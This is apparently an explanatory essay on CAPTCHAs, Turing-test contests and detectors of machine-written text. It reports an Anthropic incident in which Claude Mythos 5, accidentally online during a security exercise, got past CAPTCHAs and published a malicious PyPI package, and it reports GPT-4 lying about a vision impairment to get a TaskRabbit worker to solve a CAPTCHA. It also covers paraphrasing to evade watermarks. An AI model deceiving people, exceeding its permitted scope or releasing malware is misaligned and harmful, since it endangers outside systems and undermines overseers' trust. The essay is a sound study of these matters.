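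The process check changed the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to third, and its score on restoring a scrambled picture fell from 96.5% to zero. It evidently reached the right answers in a way the check did not accept. This makes the result hard to interpret as a measure of ability, because a program that reaches the right answer in an unusual way has still solved the puzzle. Whether a site lets the program in depends on how narrowly the site defines a normal way of solving it.

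Song and colleagues report results only for models, so we can't tell how many people the same check would reject. Someone who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse, or whose hands shake, may also leave an unusual record.

Some of the results are also less reliable than they appear. GPT-5.4 aligned the slider 68.5% of the time on a clean page and 100% of the time on a cluttered one. It also restored the picture more often with the process check than without it, although the check can only turn passes into failures. Something besides the clutter or the check must have differed between the runs. The fall from 88% to 24% is too large to dismiss for this reason, but small differences between models probably mean little.

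A process check has the same weakness as every other CAPTCHA, because a computer can score the record of clicks and drags, and developers can train agents to improve that score. So far developers have mostly trained agents to complete tasks and have had little reason to care whether their mouse movements look human.

### Two reports from September 2026

In September, Lausson (2026) reported in *« I'm Not a Robot »* that an OpenAI engineer had shown GPT-6 Astra finishing all 48 levels of the browser game of the same name. The game, designed by Neal Agarwal, makes fun of CAPTCHAs with increasingly absurd levels.

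Some levels resemble real CAPTCHAs, with distorted letters or traffic lights, but others are nothing like them. *ChatGPT Astra преодолела все уровни CAPTCHA* mentions levels where the player has to find computer-generated faces among real ones, give wrong answers on purpose, or play a rhythm game with at least 85% accuracy. The model controlled the browser itself, clicking and dragging as a person would, and at the end received a certificate declaring it a verified human.

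The other story came from Anthropic's investigation of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company inside a closed simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. It set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code, and it needed an account to do so.

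The model had great trouble with the CAPTCHA on PyPI's sign-up page. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), which quotes a report by TechCrunch, nearly a hundred pages of the transcript describe its attempts to build a program to solve the puzzles. CAPTCHAs later held it up again. In one type, it had to find the picture that didn't match the others, and it went over the same pictures repeatedly without settling on an answer.

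In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) presented the two stories together and concluded, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." Both stories are true, and knowing how the second one ended makes them easier to reconcile.

In *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, Capelouto (2026) described Mythos 5 as stumped, which was right for long stretches of a 1,022-page transcript. But the model eventually got through the CAPTCHA. Anthropic reports that the model registered an account and published three versions of the package, which 15 outside systems installed before PyPI removed it.

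Much of the delay came from Mythos 5's slowness. *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model read a distorted-text CAPTCHA without difficulty and eventually learned to find the odd animal out, which meant comparing nearly identical crocodiles or spotting a cat among gorillas. But each attempt took more than two minutes, and by then the token that tied its answer to the puzzle had expired. The site therefore rejected answers that may well have been correct, and the model passed once it worked faster.

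The tasks also differed in how much trial and error they allowed. A player of Agarwal's game can use it to find out what a level requires, as one of Schneier's readers did with a level about vegetables. A real sign-up page reveals less and may treat repeated failure as a sign of a bot. GPT-6 Astra worked directly in a browser, whereas Mythos 5 spent much of its time writing software to handle the puzzle. Tools can matter even when the model stays the same. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved none of 135 puzzles with one agent framework and 4.4% with another.

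The events were also at least a month apart, though newspapers printed the stories in the same week. Anthropic first disclosed the Mythos 5 incident on 30 July, before GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

Neither story includes a pass rate. One complete run of the game shows that the model can solve every level, but we would need many runs to know how often it does. The Mythos 5 transcript records one long struggle with one site's protection. The game is also an imperfect test of whether a player is human. Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026) notes that people often fail some levels, and another of Schneier's readers, who had spent years in biology, gave up on the vegetables at level 4.

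The incident with Mythos 5 is more informative for anyone running a website, because the agent faced a real gate and kept trying to get past it for hundreds of steps. It never obtained a phone number, though it looked for free ones and for cryptocurrency to buy one. It eventually avoided needing one by using a disposable e-mail service that PyPI had not blocked. In this case, the phone number requirement, which did not test seeing or reasoning, held up better than the puzzle.

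### Paying people to solve them

A CAPTCHA can fail to keep bots out even if no machine ever solves it, because an attacker can pay people to solve it. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied this trade in *Re: CAPTCHAs*. When an attacker's program reaches a CAPTCHA, it sends the picture to a solving service. The service passes the picture to a worker, often in a low-wage country, who types the answer. The program receives the answer a few seconds later and continues.

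Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from several services that paid people to solve CAPTCHAs, and also signed up as workers. The services were usually accurate and fast enough for a site to accept their answers. Over a few years, competition had driven the price down to about a dollar per thousand puzzles by 2010, even though the puzzles had become harder to read. Workers received about half of that dollar.

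Improving the puzzle doesn't solve this problem, because the worker is a person, and a test that most people can pass will let the worker through. People pass the 27 new families of puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* almost every time. At 31 seconds per puzzle, a worker could do about 116 an hour. If the worker earned two dollars an hour, each pass would cost under two cents in wages, far less than the cheapest model in that evaluation. An attacker in early 2026 would have had little reason to use AI on those puzzles.

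Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is best understood as a cost to attackers. It keeps out those who make less than a tenth of a cent from each account, post or vote, and is a small business expense for the rest. This is a more modest claim than that a CAPTCHA tells humans and computers apart, but a website can check it by comparing the price of an answer with what an attacker stands to gain. A machine solver therefore helps attackers only when it becomes cheaper or faster than the human solvers it replaces.

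Machines can use human solvers as well. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, tested what the model could do when given some money and a researcher to carry out steps for it. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. So an agent that cannot see images can still get past a visual CAPTCHA if it can persuade or pay a person to solve it.

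### When people fail

A CAPTCHA also fails if it turns away people. As machines improve, designers are tempted to make the puzzles harder, and there was early evidence that they had gone too far. In *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010), Bursztein and colleagues reported that when three people read the same distorted image, all three gave the same answer only 71% of the time. For audio puzzles, which sites offer to blind visitors, all three agreed only 31% of the time.

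Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then used on popular websites. On distorted text, people were right 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the version, and took 9 to 15 seconds. Published programs had reached 99.8% in under a second. On the image grids of hCaptcha, a competitor of Google's service, people were right 71% to 81% of the time, and a published program was right 98% of the time.

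The human and machine figures come from different studies that used different puzzles, so the exact differences don't mean much. The direction is still clear enough, particularly for text. Good programs had become more accurate than people, so a site that used these puzzles was rejecting people more often than it rejected a good program.

More puzzles or stronger distortion could not help such a site, because machines could now read distorted text better than people could. Yet many sites still used it in 2023, ten years after a program by Goodfellow and colleagues had read the hardest version almost without error.

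## The Turing test and its contests

Unlike a CAPTCHA, which a computer marks, the Turing test needs a human judge, so the result depends on who the judge is, how long they have and what they may ask. Turing specified very little of this. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

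Turing thought this would take about a billion binary digits of storage, or roughly 125 megabytes. Home computers had that much memory by 2000. Programs that could pass the test took longer, and how much longer depends on the version of the test.

### What Turing left open

The 70% was Turing's prediction, not a pass mark. His criterion was that the interrogator should go wrong as often with a machine in the game as with two people. An interrogator who can't tell a person from a machine will pick out the person half the time. A machine that fulfils the prediction fools interrogators 30% of the time, while one they can't tell from a person fools them 50% of the time. Organisers of later tests have used both 30% and 50% as the pass mark.

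Turing also didn't say whether the interrogators should be experts or how hard they should try. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that the Turing test is a family of similar tests rather than a single one. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he contrasts friendly conversation with aggressive probing. An ordinary person who chats with a machine may take it for human, while an AI expert who sets traps for it does not.

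In Turing's three-party game, the interrogator questions two players and knows that one of them is a machine. Many later experiments use a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one player and says whether it is human. A trusting interrogator can then call every player human, which is impossible in the three-party game.

Each combination of settings has its own shelf life, and some combinations failed decades before others.

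### The Loebner Prize

Turing saw no need to run the experiment in 1950, because he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones available. The Computer Museum in Boston hosted what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, had put up a yearly prize for the most human-like program, and reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test.

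*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize competition, held in 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could get through an open conversation, so they limited each player to a single topic and required the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". They chose ten judges with no special knowledge of computing from people who had answered a newspaper advertisement. Equipment failures cut the number of human players from four to two and each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the two people and six programs from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were human.

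On average, the judges ranked both people as more human than all six programs. But five of the ten judges classified Joseph Weintraub's program as human, a 50% share compared with the 30% Turing had forecast for the end of the century.

Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. His program used the methods of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, which picks out keywords and repeats the user's sentences with the pronouns swapped. This often produces nonsense, but a judge who expected whimsy could take the nonsense for wit. Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, who also give irrelevant answers. Weizenbaum responded with a mock model of an autistic patient that never replied, and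 pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. So even expert judges are of little help if a program plays a character that excuses any response.

The rules protected this strategy by banning trickery. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program, Weintraub suggested two methods that the ban ruled out. He would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, or he would ask the same question several times.

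Shieber argued that the competition had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome and that the technology was not ready for it. He still thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding a loophole and using it elegantly. The best entry won each year, however bad the entries were, so a small team did better to look for ways to disguise its program than to work on understanding language. Robert Epstein, who organised the event, concluded from it that there had been little progress since ELIZA. Shieber rightly called this conclusion dubious, since a contest that rewards disguise is weak evidence of the state of the field.

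Loebner defended his contest in print that same year and kept it going. By 1997 the organisers had dropped the limit on topics, and a program called CONVERSE won that year. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, it had strong opinions about a couple Bill Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. The 1998 winner, from Australia, posed as a teenage castaway asking for help over the internet. Open topics had made the contest harder, but entrants could still give their programs characters from whom judges would expect little.

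*Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that no program had won the main prize. It was still unclaimed after the contest last ran in 2019.

### Eugene Goostman

Before large language models, the best-known claim that a program had passed the Turing test came from the University of Reading, which ran a contest at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations with a program and a hidden person side by side, and could ask about anything. A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, convinced ten of them that it was human. The university counted fooling more than 30% of the judges as a pass, and announced that a computer had passed the test for the first time.

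The most obvious objection is that this mark came from Turing's forecast, not his criterion. Thirty judges are also too few for a threshold like this. If one of the ten judges it fooled had decided otherwise, the program would have scored exactly 30%, not above it. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%. The same program had fooled 29% of judges in a contest at Bletchley Park two years before, and nobody announced that as a pass.

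Critics also objected to the character, because a 13-year-old boy writing in his second language has an excuse for bad grammar and for not knowing things. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had a large bet on the Turing test, published his own conversation with the program to show how poor it was. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

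The objections are sound, but the result was more than a repeat of 1991, because the judges were free to choose their questions. If we take Turing's forecast literally, Goostman fulfilled it about fourteen years late, but read that way, the forecast was too easy to fulfil.

### Language models in the three-party game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first convincing pass of the three-party game, in experiments at the University of California San Diego. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and a separate group of 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They released the first results in spring 2025 and added a longer version of the test before the journal *PNAS* published the work in May 2026.

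Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The machines' replies arrived after a delay based on message length, so that their speed would not give them away. A typical game lasted a little over four minutes and contained eight messages.

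The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B as the serious candidates, and the older GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each took the test with two sets of instructions. The basic instructions told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it recent news and details of the study. The persona instructions added a character to play, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o received only the basic instructions.

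The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games and LLaMa with the persona won 56%. ELIZA won 23% and GPT-4o won 21%. The table shows the results for each group separately, along with those of the later fifteen-minute games.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
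|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | not tested |

ELIZA was included to show that the interrogators were not simply guessing, and its low score shows that they were not. The score also shows that the Reading contest set a low mark. ELIZA is about sixty years old, yet it fooled Prolific workers 27% of the time, only a few points short of the 30% that made headlines in 2014.

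LLaMa's pass is less secure than GPT-4.5's. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, so a model could pass partly because there were too few games to detect a difference. LLaMa won 45% of 108 games, so it may have been slightly less convincing as a human than a student was. GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so this concern doesn't apply to it.

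The fifteen-minute run used 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games and could not stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Both language models passed again. Since the model changed along with the time limit, GPT-5's 59% doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would have done in longer conversations. LLaMa and ELIZA played at both lengths, and each did about ten points worse at fifteen minutes with the same kind of participant. Either drop could be chance, but together they suggest that extra time helps interrogators somewhat, though not enough to pick out LLaMa more than half the time.

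### What it means to beat real people

The interrogator always picks either the machine or the person as the human, so when GPT-4.5 was picked in 73% of its games, the people playing against it were picked in only 27%. This seems paradoxical, because a machine shouldn't seem more human than a person does.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games. A rate that far above 50% shows that they could tell it apart from people but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Reversing every verdict would have made them right in those 73% of games. Jones and Bergen accept that, in one sense, the model therefore failed a test of indistinguishability. They argue that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person who is dull or unusually well informed.

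At the first Loebner contest, in 1991, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one did so because they thought no human would know that much. Ignorance was also one of the better signs of a human in the San Diego games. Turing seems to have foreseen this. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets the sum wrong.

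Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and sonnets, but only 12% of the San Diego games included any test of knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. The most common reasons for a verdict concerned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase. Jones and Bergen therefore read the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not intelligence. That is reasonable given what their interrogators did, though harder questions would have measured something else.

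The result of a Turing test depends on what people expect, so it can change even if the models stay the same. Interrogators in these games never learned whether they had been right. If people practiced with feedback, or just got used to chatbots that write in lower-case slang, the same model might do worse next year. A CAPTCHA has no comparable way to become harder for the same machine.

### The same model with different instructions

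Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. The basic GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Someone who tested only that version in early 2025 would have concluded that one of the world's best language models was about as convincing as a 1960s chatbot, and would have underestimated what the model could do.

Even the basic instructions helped the models, since a commercial chatbot with no instructions would normally say that it is an AI. A failed test therefore shows only that a model fails with particular instructions, and its win rate is a lower bound on what it could achieve with others. The persona's 73% is also a lower bound, because Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study, and a longer search might have found a better one.

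The effect also makes some published comparisons misleading. GPT-4o was tested without the persona in this study, so its 21% should be compared with the 36% that GPT-4.5 scored without it. Reports often use GPT-4.5's 73% with the persona instead, which makes the newer model seem more than three times as convincing. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* incorrectly states that every language model had a persona. In an earlier two-party experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

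The persona may be the same trick that Weintraub used. An introverted teenager has an excuse for short answers, much as a boy from Odessa has an excuse for bad grammar. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine in the three-party game has to seem more human than the person in the other chat, and that superficial tricks can't achieve this on their own. ELIZA's results support this, since it is also evasive and mostly lost. But nobody gave the human witnesses a character to play, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also posed as introverted 19-year-olds. Until someone runs that version, we can't say how much of the 73% comes from the model's skill at conversation and how much from a well-chosen character.

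### Two-hour interviews and expert judges

The strictest version of the Turing test with agreed rules comes from a 2002 bet. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Kurzweil $20,000, payable to charity, that no machine would pass by 2029. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) requires three judges to each interview one computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial. A session includes at least three trials. The computer and the people interviewed may all invent a life history.

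At least two of the three judges must call the computer human. The judges also rank the four players from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. The rules don't specify how many trials in a session the computer must pass, and they don't require expert judges. Each side names one member of a committee, those two agree on a third, and the committee chooses the judges. Much of the difficulty therefore depends on whom the committee picks.

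This is a much deeper test than a five-minute chat, but three votes are weak statistical evidence. Even a machine indistinguishable from the people could fail a trial through bad luck in the rankings. The San Diego experiments collected hundreds of verdicts, but on short conversations.

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) also disagreed about why a machine would pass or fail. Kapor thought that a computer without a body or feelings could not fool a clever judge who asked about physical and emotional experience, because most such knowledge is tacit and never written in books. Kurzweil expected detailed study of the brain to produce machines that could pass, and thought no simpler method would be enough for a properly designed test.

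So far the evidence goes against Kapor's argument. Questions about human experience were among the least effective in the San Diego games, probably because people have written so much about experiences like love that a model can learn what to say. But Kapor had in mind two hours with a determined judge, and those games were much shorter. Passing the short version of the test also didn't require Kurzweil's route of scanning brains, since the models that passed it learned from text.

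No session under the bet's rules appears to have taken place, so the bet is still open. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass by the deadline, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A related Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), had a central estimate of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

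It is also unclear how well experts would do against current models. In the San Diego experiments, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. But interrogators who typed something bizarre or tried standard ways of making a model drop its instructions were the most accurate. Weintraub recommended much the same approach against his own program in 1991, although the rules forbade it. Few interrogators in the San Diego experiments tried it, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway, so the finding is only weak evidence that trained judges would do better. Jones and Bergen leave testing experts, rewarding correct verdicts and allowing longer conversations to future work.

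Putting the versions side by side shows how far apart their dates are.

| Version | Judges | Mark | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a paranoid patient, from transcripts | Psychiatrists | Judges do no better than chance | 1972 |
| One topic, about 7 minutes | Members of the public, tricks forbidden | 30% fooled | 1991 |
| Any topic, 5 minutes | Invited judges | 30% fooled | 2014 |
| Any topic, 5 minutes | Students and Prolific workers | 50% fooled | 2025 |
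| Any topic, 15 minutes | Prolific workers | 50% fooled | 2026 |
| Any topic, 2 hours | Chosen by the bet's committee | 2 of 3 judges fooled, plus ranking | Not yet held |

People who say machines passed the Turing test in 1991 and people who say they still haven't can therefore both cite a real test. The gaps between the rows also depend on when someone ran each version. For example, nobody ran the fifteen-minute test in 2025, and GPT-4.5 might well have passed it.

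### A target or a by-product?

Entrants in the Loebner contest were trying to pass a Turing test. The contest was held each year, with a cash prize and a scoring rule. In 28 years, entrants got better at disguising their programs as human, but none won the main prize. The models that passed a Turing test in 2025 came from companies with other aims.

Those companies trained their models in ways that make passing harder. A commercial assistant is supposed to be polite, well informed and open about being an AI, all of which give it away. This fits the models' poor results with the basic instructions. Ben Bergen told UC San Diego that the models seem able to appear human but less able to work out on their own what that would take. Two researchers supplied what was missing with a short description of a character, so the deliberate effort to pass came at the very end and took little work.

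Calling success on the Turing test a "by-product" is still not quite right, because language models learn to predict what people wrote next, which is itself a form of imitation. This training uses no interrogator's verdicts, but it rewards something very close to what an interrogator looks for. Developers then adjust the model using people's judgments of which answers they prefer, which also teaches it how people react. The Turing test was therefore unusually likely to be passed through general progress in language models.

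Fraudsters and sellers of artificial companions now have a direct reason to want machines that pass the Turing test, because they gain if victims or customers believe they are talking to a person. Developers could train a convincing character into a model instead of describing it in a prompt. The test that fraudsters and sellers need to pass is also easier than any in the table, because the person in the conversation usually doesn't know it is a test.

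## Detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Teachers run essays through detectors, and some editors run submissions through them. A detector does the job of the judge in a Turing test, but with a large handicap that Schnell (2026) describes in *Who Wrote This?*. It has only the finished text, so it can't follow up on an odd passage with another question, as a judge can.

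### From a text to a verdict

A detector first turns the text into a number. Many early detectors used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each word from the words before it. Language models tend to generate likely words, so low perplexity is some evidence that a machine wrote the text. Other detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine writing to tell the two apart.

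The detector then compares the number with a threshold and labels every text at or above it as machine-written. The catch rate, which researchers call the true positive rate, is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a catch rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

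To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The percentage a teacher sees is often neither of these rates. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" might be a raw score rescaled to look like a probability, or the share of sentences that resemble machine writing. Most readers will think it is the chance that the student cheated, which no detector can work out from the text alone.

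### Why false accusations set the threshold

Missing a machine-written essay leaves a school no worse off than if it had no detector, but accusing an honest student does harm the school would otherwise have avoided. Schools therefore usually decide how many false accusations they can tolerate, set the detector's threshold to match, and accept the resulting catch rate.

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, of which machines wrote 100. A detector that catches 90% of machine essays, with a false positive rate of 1%, flags 90 machine essays and 9 human ones. If the school accuses every student whose essay is flagged, about one in eleven of the accused is innocent. Now suppose the students who use AI learn to evade the detector, and its catch rate drops to 20%. It flags 20 machine essays and the same 9 human ones, so 9 of the 29 accused students are innocent. Evasion has made each accusation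 less reliable, even though the false positive rate is still 1%.

How often a detector's flags are correct also depends on how common cheating is. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If machines write half of all essays, 95% of the detector's flags are correct. If they write only 1%, about 16% of its flags are correct.

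Even a detector with a 1% false positive rate can wrongly flag many students. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, claims a rate below 1% per document, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Vanderbilt University switched that detector off in August 2023. According to *DoPE* (2026), the university reasoned that a 1% rate across the 75,000 papers it handled in a year would mean about 750 wrongful accusations. At the same rate, a student who hands in 40 essays over a degree has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors fall at random.

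### The detectors of 2023

The errors fall more heavily on non-native speakers of English. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. Schnell reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays passed every detector. *DoPE* reports that the rate was close to zero for essays by native speakers.

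Liang and colleagues traced much of the difference to perplexity. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which makes their prose predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained some machine writing.

Other detectors may not share this bias. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test. These separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no disadvantage for non-native writers. Schnell's explanation is that a detector's error rate applies only to the kind of text and writer it was measured on. A school that buys a detector based on one published rate is assuming that its students resemble the people in the test.

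OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. By OpenAI's figures, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, the school with 1,000 essays would make 26 correct accusations and 81 false ones. Other early detectors weren't very effective either, as Axios recalled in *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers* (2024).

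### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detection must become harder as language models improve, however good the detector.

The argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. For any set of possible texts, there is some probability that a text written by a person falls in the set, and some probability that a text written by a machine does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

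The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its catch rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV:

catch rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Averaging this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and remembering that a catch rate can't exceed 1, gives the bound

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The table applies both formulas. The last two columns return to the 1,000 essays, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

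| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest catch rate at 1% false positives | Correct and false accusations | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 91 and 9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 51 and 9 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 11 and 9 | 45% |

If the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.875, it would still miss about half of all machine-written essays at a threshold strict enough for a school. At a TV of 0.1, it would be little better than accusing students at random. Real detectors do worse than these limits because nobody knows the true probabilities.

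The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about how large TV is and whether it is rising or falling. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV falls as models improve, because better models write more like people, and they supported this with two experiments. They first trained small neural networks to imitate artificial three-word texts, for which TV can be calculated exactly, and the larger ones came closer to the original. They then sorted the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 into five groups, replaced each word or word fragment with its group, and compared the resulting patterns with those of real web text. The estimated distance shrank from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest.

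This is weak evidence for a claim about modern chatbots. Merging a whole vocabulary into five groups hides most of the ways two texts can differ, so the estimates are only lower limits on the real distance. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and was trained only to continue text, whereas today's assistants have the polite manner that helped judges identify models in the San Diego Turing tests. A model can become much more capable while its ordinary prose stays easy to recognise.

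### More text, more evidence

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the bound applies to a decision about a single text. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Small differences between human and machine writing then become detectable, just as a coin's slight bias shows after ten thousand tosses but not after ten.

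They showed that the TV between two collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially as n grows, provided that human and machine writing differ at all. To reach an AUROC of ε, the best detector needs a number of texts on the order of

(1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − ε)).

As with repeated CAPTCHAs, halving the distance between human and machine writing quadruples the number of texts needed to tell them apart. But reading more posts requires no effort from the account's owner, unlike solving more puzzles.

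The reply works well for bot accounts. It helps a teacher less, because the teacher has one essay and can't assume that the student's earlier essays came from the same author, human or machine. A longer essay contains more evidence, but its sentences aren't independent. Schnell points out that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but its error isn't guaranteed to shrink to zero without further assumptions about how human and machine writing differ. The two results are compatible, since one concerns what happens as machine writing becomes more like human writing, and the other concerns how much evidence is needed to detect whatever difference remains.

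Developers could also make machine text easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern created when the model slightly favours certain words. A matching detector then looks for the pattern. Sadasivan and colleagues report that one such scheme caught 99.3% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate, but only 9.7% after another model had repeatedly paraphrased them. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well. People can also avoid watermarks by switching to a model that doesn't add them.

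### What detectors could do by 2026

By 2025, the best commercial detectors were far better than those Liang and colleagues had tested. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared four detectors on reviews, news, blogs, novels and résumés. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which summarises their results, reports error rates near zero for Pangram, a commercial detector. The open-source detector in the study wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts in some genres. The Decoder reported that two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, kept false positives at or below 1% on longer texts but struggled with very short ones.

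In mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors on text from newer models. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine passages under two conditions, with 297 passages in each. In the first, the model received only a short request, such as to write a story about a lost dog. In the second, it saw samples of an author's real work and had to write something new in the same style.

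| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 |

The detectors made almost no mistakes on plain machine text. They missed between a tenth and nearly a fifth of the imitations, and most of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses were in scientific writing. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, but only 5 of the 198 imitations of bloggers and fiction writers. This is probably because scientists follow strict conventions, which leave less room for human and machine prose to differ. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10%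 to 6%.

A detector's catch rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed TV, so a good detector shows that TV is at least that large. Pangram's results put TV for 500-word passages close to 1 for plain machine text and around 0.9 for imitations. By mid-2026, TV had not fallen far enough to make detection hopeless, at least for this mix of writing. Imitation moves machine text closer to human text, as Sadasivan and colleagues expected, but the initial distance was very large.

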